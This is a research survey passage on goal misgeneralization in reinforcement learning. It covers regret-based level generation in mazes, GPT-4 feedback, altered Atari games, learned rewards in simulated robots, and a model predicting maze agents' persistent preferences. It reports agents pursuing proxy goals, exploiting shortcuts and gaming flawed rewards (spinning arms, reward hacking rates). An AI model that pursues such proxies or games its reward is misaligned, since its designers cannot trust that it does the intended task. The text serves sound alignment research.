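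ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) also makes small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, to the levels the agent has just trained on. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variants of a distinguishing level already in the collection.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level. The researchers could calculate it exactly in these small mazes, using the shortest path to the cheese or, for keys and chests, a comparison of 21,600 possible orders of collection. In most environments this is impossible, so they also tested an estimate:

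estimated regret = highest return ever achieved in the level − current average return in the level

An adversary that looks only for low returns does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the cheese in the corner environment, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the collection for most values of α, compared with about 18% of newly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Regret-based methods quickly discard unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better.

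### The measured thresholds

With domain randomization, agents in "cheese in the corner" and "keys and chests" pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In "cheese on a dish", 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in "cheese in the corner" at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

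Converting these shares into numbers of levels shows how much contrary evidence an agent can ignore. In the two cheese environments, agents trained for 200 million steps, on 256 mazes at a time for 128 steps each. With domain randomization, that is about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of these had randomly placed cheese, too few to correct the agent in the cheese-in-the-corner environment. At 0.001%, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the mix during training, but it could keep them and make more of them.

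Longer training also gives an agent more distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization in cheese on a dish to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based agents had done after 200 million steps. Regret-based training took about twice as long for the same number of learning steps, so a fair test has to give domain randomization more of them.

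When none of the training levels were distinguishing, the main version of ACCEL had no such levels to multiply and failed too. A version whose edits could move the cheese anywhere still succeeded. The designers have to let edits change the cheese's position, but they don't need to guess that this is the variation that matters.

The thresholds depend on the environment and even on how it presents the proxy, so neither 10% nor 1% is a general requirement. Marking the dish in more grids made domain randomization much less robust, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before. Average returns can also hide failures. When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents failed to get it in certain positions.

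### When estimated regret misleads

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate is accurate only if the agent has at some point done well in the level. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that spends its time on keys is unlikely to open all three chests by chance.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the best possible return in such a level is 3, the agent has never earned more than 1, and its current average is 0.9. Its regret is 2.1, but the estimate is only 0.1. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, chests are easy to find, so the agent may once have earned the maximum of 3 and now average 2.5. Its regret and the estimate are then both 0.5. The adversary therefore ranks the second level higher, although the agent has much more to learn from the first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility made the problem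 worse by letting the adversary follow the biased estimates more freely.

Later research confirms that estimating regret is difficult. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, trained agents in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal. Few random mazes require the key, and agents trained by level replay with either of the two common regret estimates did extremely poorly in test mazes that required it. The researchers proposed a score that is high if the agent at some point seemed likely to earn more than the critic expected later in the same run. Replay with this score did much better in 13 × 13 mazes. In 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes, a method that builds each maze as the agent explores it did better still, but training took about four times as long.

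Mead and colleagues tested for skill, so it is unclear how well their score would expose a proxy goal. The critic of a corner-seeking agent would predict reward in the corner, and the score should rise when none arrives. But to avoid unsolvable levels, the method sets the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. It would therefore ignore any maze where the agent never happens to touch the cheese.

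Some researchers instead select levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this measure, citing evidence that the common regret estimates correlate poorly with it. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. If an agent always walks past the cheese, p is 0 and so is learnability, even though its regret is maximal. Learnability might help with an agent that sometimes pursues the intended goal, but it would give no priority to the levels most needed by an agent that always pursues a proxy.

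### Levels that cannot be generated, and rewards that are wrong

Regret-based training does not require designers to know the proxy in advance, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels.

The first assumption is easy to satisfy in a maze. For more realistic tasks, the researchers suggest simulators and learned models that generate environments, but an adversary can search only the situations these tools produce. If the delivery company's simulator always puts the only lit lamp on the recipient's desk, no search through its buildings will find one where the lamp and the name on the label indicate different desks. If designers cannot produce distinguishing levels before deployment, they need another approach, such as the requests for help that Trinh and colleagues tested.

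The second assumption is harder to check because it concerns situations that designers may never have considered. Suppose they reward the mouse for reaching the corner, as a convenient sign that it has got the cheese. This works as long as the cheese is always in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, the reward is wrong, and an adversary that uses it would penalize an agent for going to the cheese. Regret-based training could then teach the proxy more thoroughly than ordinary training would. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be faulty in such cases, and propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain in them. ACE, the method that Armstrong and colleagues tested in CoinRun, does something similar by keeping two candidate reward functions.

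### Asking a language model what could go wrong

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) considers the case where designers cannot change the training levels or have no reward for new ones. It uses GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to suggest how an agent's training might fail to generalize and then to judge the agent's behaviour in new situations.

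The researchers used the Procgen maze, with the cheese in a region of size 0 to 10 at the top right. After 50 million training steps, they paused training and collected 300 of the agent's runs. They gave GPT-4 examples as text, with the maze as a grid of numbers and the path as a list of coordinates, along with the intended goal of reaching the cheese. In 80% of queries, the response included the point that the training mazes did not separate the cheese from its location. The responses also listed other possible problems, such as moving walls and larger mazes, which the researchers set aside. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the answer when they picked it from the list.

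The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and formed about 1,800 pairs from 158 runs. GPT-4 chose the better run in each pair. It favoured whichever run came second, choosing it 56% of the time, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. From these preferences they trained a reward model, a network that assigns a reward r to each step. If S₁ and S₂ are the total rewards for two runs, the model predicts that GPT-4 prefers the first with probability:

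P(first preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

The agent trained for its last 25 million steps in the original mazes again, with the reward model replacing the game's reward. In tests where the cheese could be anywhere, it earned more reward than an ordinarily trained agent at seven region sizes (2 to 7, and 9) and about the same at the others. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, so even a perfect reward model could not have distinguished the two goals. The experiment apparently compared one agent per method at each size, so differences between random seeds may explain part of the gains.

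GPT-4 solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases. Half of the paths did, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as evidence that a language model can supervise an agent at a task it cannot do itself. The advantage is modest here, because checking a path in these mazes mostly means comparing its last square with the position of the cheese. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so its scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

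In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model redesign its own training levels. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to plan paths for several agents on a grid with holes. After each round, the model received a summary of its failures and set the mix of map sizes, holes and conflicts for the next round. On test maps with three agents, it produced valid plans 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained on a random configuration.

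This method corrects missing skills that show up as failures in validation. A model with a misgeneralized goal could pass every validation level in which the proxy still works, leaving no failures to summarize. GPT-4's suggestion to move the cheese did not depend on seeing the agent fail, because Nait El Barj and Sautory had asked it to imagine how an agent that was succeeding in training might fail elsewhere.

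## Altered Atari games and simulated robots

In most of the mazes and gridworlds, researchers arranged the training levels so that a proxy would work. Commercial designers made Atari games for human players, so any proxies an agent finds in them are unintentional. The games give some idea of how often agents go wrong when researchers haven't set up the failure, but they make it harder to tell exactly what went wrong.

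### Editing a game's memory

The code of these games is proprietary, so researchers can't simply rewrite the rules. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes a game's memory while it runs. An Atari console stores a game's current state, such as the position of each object, in numbered memory cells. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

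Other changes take more care. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 has any effect. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the program keeps writing the opponent's old position back into memory while the ball is heading towards the agent, so the opponent stands still. The opponent moves normally again once the agent returns the ball.

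The first release contained 50 variants of 16 games. By the time of the main study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), the collection had grown to more than 224 variants of more than 33 games.

Most of the variants make the game easier or change only its appearance. Earlier researchers tested agents on harder versions, where a low score may just mean that the agent lacks a skill the new version requires. A person who understands a game should do at least as well when its dangers are removed. If an agent does worse on these variants, it probably relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicted the right action in training but wasn't the reason the action was right.

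### How far the scores fell

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from the screen image, on 17 games and 32 variants. The six included PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games and did not learn during the tests.

For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played a variant for 15 minutes. The researchers measured the change in score relative to random play:

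change = ((M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)) / |M_old − R_old|

M is the player's average score and R is the score of an agent that acts at random. A change of −100% means the player has become no better than random.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changed the maze. The agents' scores fell on most variants, often to the level of random play. IMPALA handled the changes best among the image-based agents, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

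| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |

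The percentages can make people seem better at the game than they were. A random agent scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so by the formula PPO's score fell by 85% and IMPALA's by 10%, while people's rose by 55%. But the people were beginners who lost heavily in both versions. In the lazy enemy version, their average of −12.2 is so uncertain that it may be no better than PPO's −15.

The design also favours people in two ways. They could learn from their mistakes during their 15 minutes with the variant, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. They always played the variant last, after the most practice. Both advantages widen the gap between people and agents, but neither explains why an agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0.

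Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *JAXtari*, which reimplements more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the code directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the games scored lower in most of the modified versions, including simplified ones.

### Following the opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered the Pong shortcut by building agents whose decisions people could read. Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In the Pong example they examined, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

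This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down with the ball after a small delay, and their heights are more than 99% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary image-based agents used the same shortcut by making the opponent invisible but leaving it in play. Without retraining, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. An observer could not have predicted this from importance maps, which mark the parts of the image that affect an agent's decision, because the maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected for an agent that plays properly.

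The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the readable agent. It learned to play Pong well whether or not the opponent was visible. The ball's position is therefore enough to win, and the agent had used the opponent's paddle only because it was available.

An invisible opponent makes the whole image unfamiliar, which could lower a network's score for other reasons. The lazy enemy version is a cleaner test because every object stays on the screen. In the first HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. PPO agents trained against the lazy enemy scored 18.1 against it, so this version is no harder to learn.

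IMPALA's small loss in the later study shows that agents do not always depend on this shortcut. But IMPALA also scored lower than PPO in ordinary Pong, 9 against 18.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

An agent given a list of objects can still learn shortcuts, because the list includes the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues nevertheless found that object-centred agents usually coped better. The decision-tree agents lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games.

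The advantage is greatest when only the appearance of the game changes. One kind of agent used PPO but saw the image with everything except the objects masked out. When the researchers coloured its boxer red, its score fell from 94 to 80, while ordinary PPO's fell from 99 to −1. It also did much better than ordinary PPO against the lazy enemy in Pong, where its score fell only from 18 to 12.

Changes to how a game works still caused large drops in score. In Freeway with stopped cars, the masked agent's score fell from 33 to 0, which was worse than ordinary PPO. Blüml and colleagues conclude that object-centred input helps but is not enough by itself.

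### Wrong goals or missing skills?

The first HackAtari paper treats shortcut learning in reinforcement learning as the same thing as goal misgeneralization. Blüml and colleagues also describe the agents as misaligned, because they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They argue that if people find a variant easier, difficulty cannot explain why the agents fail on it.

This argument shows that the agents relied on something the task does not require, but not that they pursued another goal. By definition, goal misgeneralization requires an agent to keep its skill, and a change that a person barely notices can destroy a network's skill. Each variant therefore has to be judged separately.

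In Boxing, the PPO agent scores −1 after the colour change, while a random agent scores about 1. These scores give no evidence that the PPO agent is doing anything well. It has probably lost track of which boxer it controls, which would be a capability failure.

**Freeway.** Four of the six image-based agents scored between 0 and 0.4 when the cars stopped. They may have learned to wait for a car to pass, and so kept waiting when the cars stood still. In another variant, which stops the cars at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11, the reverse of how they fared in the first variant. This pattern looks more like reactions to particular arrangements of cars than like a consistent goal other than crossing the road.

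In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, according to the game's documentation. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. In their work on readable agents, Delfosse and colleagues classify this as an ill-defined reward, a different problem from the one in Pong. If the designer wanted a rescue, the original game is a case of reward misspecification. When the monkeys are removed, the agent has nothing to punch, and it never learned to climb.

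Removing the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo doesn't make it easier for a learning algorithm, either. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO from scratch on this version, and it scored 0 after 10 million frames. The same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels, where people averaged 50,000 points. People can work out that the goal is at the top, but an agent that learns by trial and error needs some reward along the way, and removing the monkeys removes the reward that was easiest to find.

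**Pong** is the best candidate for a wrong goal. If the agent moved smoothly into line with the motionless opponent and let the ball go past, it would be pursuing the goal of staying level with the other paddle with full skill, which fits Koch and colleagues' definition.

The same movements would also fit an agent that has the right goal, returning the ball, but a false belief about where the ball is, because it has always estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The maze agent that walks past the cheese raises a similar question about whether its goal or its belief is wrong, but in that case experiments inside the network at least showed that it detects the cheese.

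Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence that the agent kept its skill, which a game score of −15 does not provide. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* checked for this by scoring its cheese-seeking agents under the proxy goal as well as the intended one, to confirm that low returns came from pursuing the proxy and not from incompetence. In keys and chests, where a proxy goal is hard to define, it counted the keys each agent carried. In Pong, the equivalent would be to record how closely the agent's paddle matches the height of the motionless opponent.

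HackAtari therefore provides strong evidence that agents rely on shortcuts in games that weren't designed to contain them, but much weaker evidence that they learn the wrong goals. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge in the JAXtari paper that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, and they recommend reporting different kinds of change separately.

Editable code also allows more informative tests. HackAtari cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo because the game's memory does not store their positions, but JAXtari can. If an agent had learned to climb, a researcher could move a ladder and see whether the agent went to the ladder's new position or its old one. PPO can also complete 100 million steps from pixels in less than an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers can repeat training with many random seeds.

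### Imitating an expert in MuJoCo

No published experiment appears to directly demonstrate goal misgeneralization in MuJoCo. The closest evidence comes from research on imitation learning and on rewards learned from people's preferences.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied policies that learn to predict what an expert would do. They give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can very accurately predict braking in recordings of the driver. When the network drives the car, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian.

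The researchers reproduced this in a simple car-on-a-hill task, three Atari games and MuJoCo's Hopper, a one-legged robot. They trained two sets of networks on the same demonstrations. One set also received the expert's previous action, which usually resembles the next one. For Hopper, the other set received random noise in its place. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations left out of training. But when they controlled the game or robot themselves, the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did.

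De Haan and colleagues also cite figures from another team's driving simulator, where the extra information was a record of the car's recent path. The policy with this record predicted the expert better than the policy without it, but drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269, and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4).

These policies were trained to match the expert and never received a reward. When they rely on the previous action, the result is usually poor control rather than skilled pursuit of another goal. The experiment is closer to the Pong shortcut than to CoinRun because, as in Pong, the policy uses a signal that happens to accompany the right action.

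To fix this, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset controls the robot best. They either run the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. As in the mazes, correcting the policy requires information missing from the original training data.

### Learning the wrong reward

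In the second line of research, a network learns a reward function from comparisons between pairs of runs, and an agent then trains on that reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three simulated robot arms. In Reacher, the arm has to move its tip to a target. The second arm has to feed a person with a spoon, and the third has to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

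The researchers used each task's known true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. They trained the reward models on 52,326 comparisons, then trained agents on either the learned reward or the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
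| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the agent learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In the feeding task, the spoon had almost always approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to give higher rewards for moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. A reward model can rank nearly all the runs in its test set correctly and still give a high reward to behaviour that none of those runs contained.

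The problem was the learned reward, which gave the spinning arm 45.0 and an arm trained on the true reward only 3.4. The failure is therefore reward misspecification. Tien and colleagues also distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is present throughout training.

The reward model itself, however, failed in a way that resembles goal misgeneralization. Its training data were correct but fitted several explanations, and the model learned one that failed outside those data. When the researchers removed inputs that do not affect the true reward in Reacher, such as joint angles and angular velocities, the resulting agents did far better.

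Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks to study the same problem because, they write, Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks "cannot easily be used to test reward confusion failures". In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes still only at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere.

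Their method chooses which runs a person should compare next to learn as much as possible about the reward. In a task where the agent carries the glass past a row of lava, the method raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 over five seeds. They describe the statistical evidence across the tasks as not particularly strong. As in the work of Tien and colleagues, the learned reward is faulty, and the agent pursues it as it should.

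### Why walking robots offer few rival goals

The usual MuJoCo tasks are poor places to look for a wrong goal. In a typical locomotion task, the robot receives a reward at every step:

reward = forward speed + bonus for staying upright − cost of effort

In CoinRun, the only reward comes at the end of a level, so anything that is reliably present at that moment can serve as a proxy. In locomotion tasks, a proxy for the reward would have to rise and fall with the robot's speed throughout training. The robot also observes mostly its own joint angles and velocities, so it has no coin, key or corner to pursue. If a researcher changes the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, the robot is likely to slow down or fall over, which is a capability failure.

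*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) measured reward hacking, a related problem in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its performance is scored. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 28.7% of the Atari episodes and 16.2% of the MuJoCo ones. The study attributes the lower rate in MuJoCo to the complexity of continuous control. These figures do not measure how often agents learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, because reward hacking requires a flawed one.

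Even a locomotion task can reward more than one goal. If a four-legged robot always starts facing along the track, it earns the same reward whether it learns to run along the track or to run in the direction its body is facing. Starting the robot at an angle to the track would distinguish the two goals.

Tasks with objects offer more ways to test which goal a robot has learned. Suppose a robot arm is trained to pick up a block that is always red and on the left of the table. A test with a red block on the right would show whether the arm reaches for the block or for the left side. The simulator records the hand's path, so researchers could also distinguish a direct reach to the wrong place from aimless movement.

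## Predicting a maze agent's preferences from its training history

Recolouring or moving an object can show what an agent pursues, but only after training. Brown and Young, whose maze agents favoured shape over colour, tried to predict this beforehand. They start from a training pipeline, the ordered list of goals an agent learned to reach. From that history, they try to predict how often the agent will reach the first object, the second, or neither before the episode ends in a maze containing two objects, which may include ones it has never seen.

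They score a prediction by how far it diverges from the observed frequencies:

loss = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the observed share of an outcome, q is the predicted share, and the sum runs over the three outcomes. A perfect prediction scores 0. Guessing one third for every outcome scores 0.368 on average in the paper's data.

A more familiar approach is to watch an agent and extrapolate from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived theoretical bounds on how accurately this can predict an agent's actions in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. Predicting from the training history is useful in practice because a designer could compare several training plans before carrying any of them out.

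### One goal, then another

Brown and Young used 8 × 8 mazes in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and the goal start on random empty squares, so the agent cannot use location as a proxy for the goal. The goal is an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which gives 12 possible training goals. Green objects, circles and hollow diamonds appear only in the tests.

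Brown and Young trained the first 108 agents with PPO in one or two stages, with only the goal object in the maze. In two-stage training, an agent might learn to reach a blue diamond, and then the same network would continue training in mazes where the goal is a red cross. They then trained more agents with a distractor, a second object that was not the goal, for a total of 298 agents.

The tests combine four colours and six shapes into 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, or more than eight million episodes across all agents.

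### Do the agents have consistent preferences?

An agent could prefer a red cross to a blue ring, the blue ring to a black plus, and the black plus to the red cross. If many agents chose in circles like this, it would make little sense to talk about what they value. Brown and Young checked by giving each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. With scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent goes to A is:

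P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If one object's score is 100 points higher than another's, the agent has a 64% chance of reaching it rather than the other. With a lead of 400 points, the chance is 91%. The outcome "neither object" also has a score, fixed at 0, so an agent is more likely to reach neither object than to reach one with a negative score.

They calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties where the observed difference was under 10 percentage points. One number per object therefore summarizes most of an agent's choices. As with the yellow gem and the red line, this doesn't show that the agent compares the two objects before it moves.

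Most scores were negative, so the typical agent ignored most of the objects. Agents whose training goals included a wider variety of features pursued more of them.

### Shape, colour and the particular object

Shape tended to matter more than colour, but the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black goals generalized mainly by shape. Black had the least influence of the training colours, presumably because the maze walls are also black.

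The earlier preference for a yellow gem over a red line suggested the opposite, and research on image classifiers doesn't establish a general rule either. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks of three architectures on simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the right label equally well. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that the features networks rely on vary with the kind of image they are trained to classify, and interprets this as evidence against fixed architectural biases. Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which they used, but given the classifier results, it may depend as much on how these particular objects look at 16 × 16 pixels.

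### What survives a second stage

The agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and later a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds while gaining a preference for crosses. Brown and Young call this value persistence, where "value" means how strongly an agent favours an object or feature, not the critic's estimate of future reward.

To confirm that the first stage was responsible, they compared agents whose pipelines differed in only one feature of the first goal. A feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher in agents that had trained on it than in agents that never had, whether or not the two goals shared their other feature.

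When the goals did share a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, which inhibited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red, but its preference for crosses was far weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

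They connect persistence to earlier findings that initial training has an outsized influence. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines that bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that damages later learning. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that more recent work has shifted its explanation from early overfitting to measurable causes such as dead neurons.

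The parallel is imperfect, because the maze agents could still learn. Their reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some pipelines it didn't drop at all, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. An old preference can therefore survive successful retraining. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) may be a closer comparison. It found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favours those closest to the original model.

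### Latent policy gradients

To predict the maze agent's preferences, Brown and Young replace the real network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a toy agent that has ten adjustable numbers. They "train" the toy agent on the same goals in the same order and read off its preferences. They call the method latent policy gradients.

Each object has a list of features, φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. The ten adjustable numbers are the latent variables, w, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The value of an object is:

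v = φ · Sw

The diagonal entries of S, the saliency matrix, make some features faster to learn than others. Its off-diagonal entries allow for confusion between features, so training on diamonds can also raise the value of circles. If S is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged, an object's value is the number for its colour plus the number for its shape.

Values determine choices by a logistic rule. With two objects in the maze, the probability that the toy agent reaches object a is:

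P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither, which has a value of 0. With only the goal in the maze, the probability of reaching it is p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)).

In each stage, the method adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second is an entropy term, which is largest when the outcome is uncertain, and τ sets its weight. Without it, a higher value would always be better and v would grow forever. The slope of h is log((1 − p)/p), which under the logistic rule equals −v, so J changes with p at the rate 1 − τv. Multiplying by the rate at which p changes with v, and by the rate at which v changes with w, gives the direction and size of each step:

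gradient = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The steps stop when v reaches 1/τ. Until then, every step points in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so the final w must be the starting point w₀ plus some multiple of Sᵀφ. Choosing the multiple that makes v equal to 1/τ gives:

w = w₀ + ((1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ

The numerator is the shortfall between the value the goal needs and the value it already has. The next stage starts from the new w. In practice, Brown and Young simulate 100 steps per stage, which closely approximates this formula.

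Geometrically, the formula is a projection. It makes the smallest change to w that gives the new goal its full value. Value persistence follows because this change leaves alone any feature that the new goal doesn't involve. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed the same kind of update in linear models trained to convergence on one task after another.

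### A worked example

Take four features in the order (red, black, cross, plus), and let S be the identity matrix, 1/τ = 4 and w₀ = 0.

The first goal is a red cross, φ = (1, 0, 1, 0). Its value is 0, so the shortfall is 4. Since ‖φ‖² = 2, red and cross each gain 2, and w becomes (2, 0, 2, 0).

The second goal is a black cross, φ = (0, 1, 1, 0). Its value is already 2 because the toy agent has learned to value crosses. The shortfall is only 2, so black and cross each gain 1, and w becomes (2, 1, 3, 0). Training on the black cross alone would have given (0, 2, 2, 0).

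All three effects appear in these numbers. The value of red stays at 2, the value of the shared cross rises to 3, and the value of black is 1 instead of 2. When the toy agent chooses between a red plus (value 2) and a black plus (value 1), the odds are e to 1 that it picks the red one, even though it trained on a black object last.

| Training goals, in order | w for (red, black, cross, plus) | Share choosing the red plus over the black plus |
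|---|---|---|
| Red cross | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 88% |
| Black cross | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 12% |
| Red cross, then black cross | (2, 1, 3, 0) | 73% |
| Black cross, then red cross | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 27% |
| Red cross, then black plus | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 50% |

The percentages exclude episodes in which the agent reaches neither object. In the last row, the two goals share no feature, so reversing the stages would make no difference, which matches the real agents' behavior.

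Psychologists have long known this pattern in animals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Leon Kamin discovered "blocking" in rats. Once a rat had fully learned that one cue predicted an outcome, it learned nothing about a second cue presented together with the first. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this by making learning depend on surprise, the difference between what the animal expects and what happens. Brown and Young note that their method strongly resembles this model. The shortfall in the formula plays the same role as surprise. The black cross is a case of partial blocking, because its shape had already supplied half the value it needed.

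### Why the second stage does not remove the first goal

Suppose the toy agent trains on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. The two objects have no features in common, so both end up with the full value of 4. In a maze that contains both, the agent goes to each equally often, although the second stage rewarded only the red cross. If the designers now want it to go only to red crosses, its visits to the blue diamond are goal misgeneralization.

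Nothing in the second stage discouraged the old preference, because none of its mazes contained a blue diamond and so none was distinguishing.

A distractor can provide the missing evidence. When one is present, the direction of each step changes to

(1 − p_goal) Sᵀφ_goal − p_distractor Sᵀφ_distractor

Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red plus, S is again the identity matrix, and the three outcomes start out equally likely. Before scaling by the step size, the update raises cross by 2/3 and lowers plus by 1/3. Both objects are red, so red rises by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Without the distractor, red would have risen as fast as cross. A distractor of the same colour therefore shifts learning towards shape. The designers could remove an old preference for blue diamonds by including blue diamonds as distractors in the second stage.

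### Fitting the model to real agents

The values of S, τ and the starting weight must be fitted to data. Brown and Young simulate each pipeline, compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust the values to reduce the loss, and repeat. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted values. Predicting a new agent's choices therefore requires observations of many other agents trained in the same kind of maze, but none of the new agent itself.

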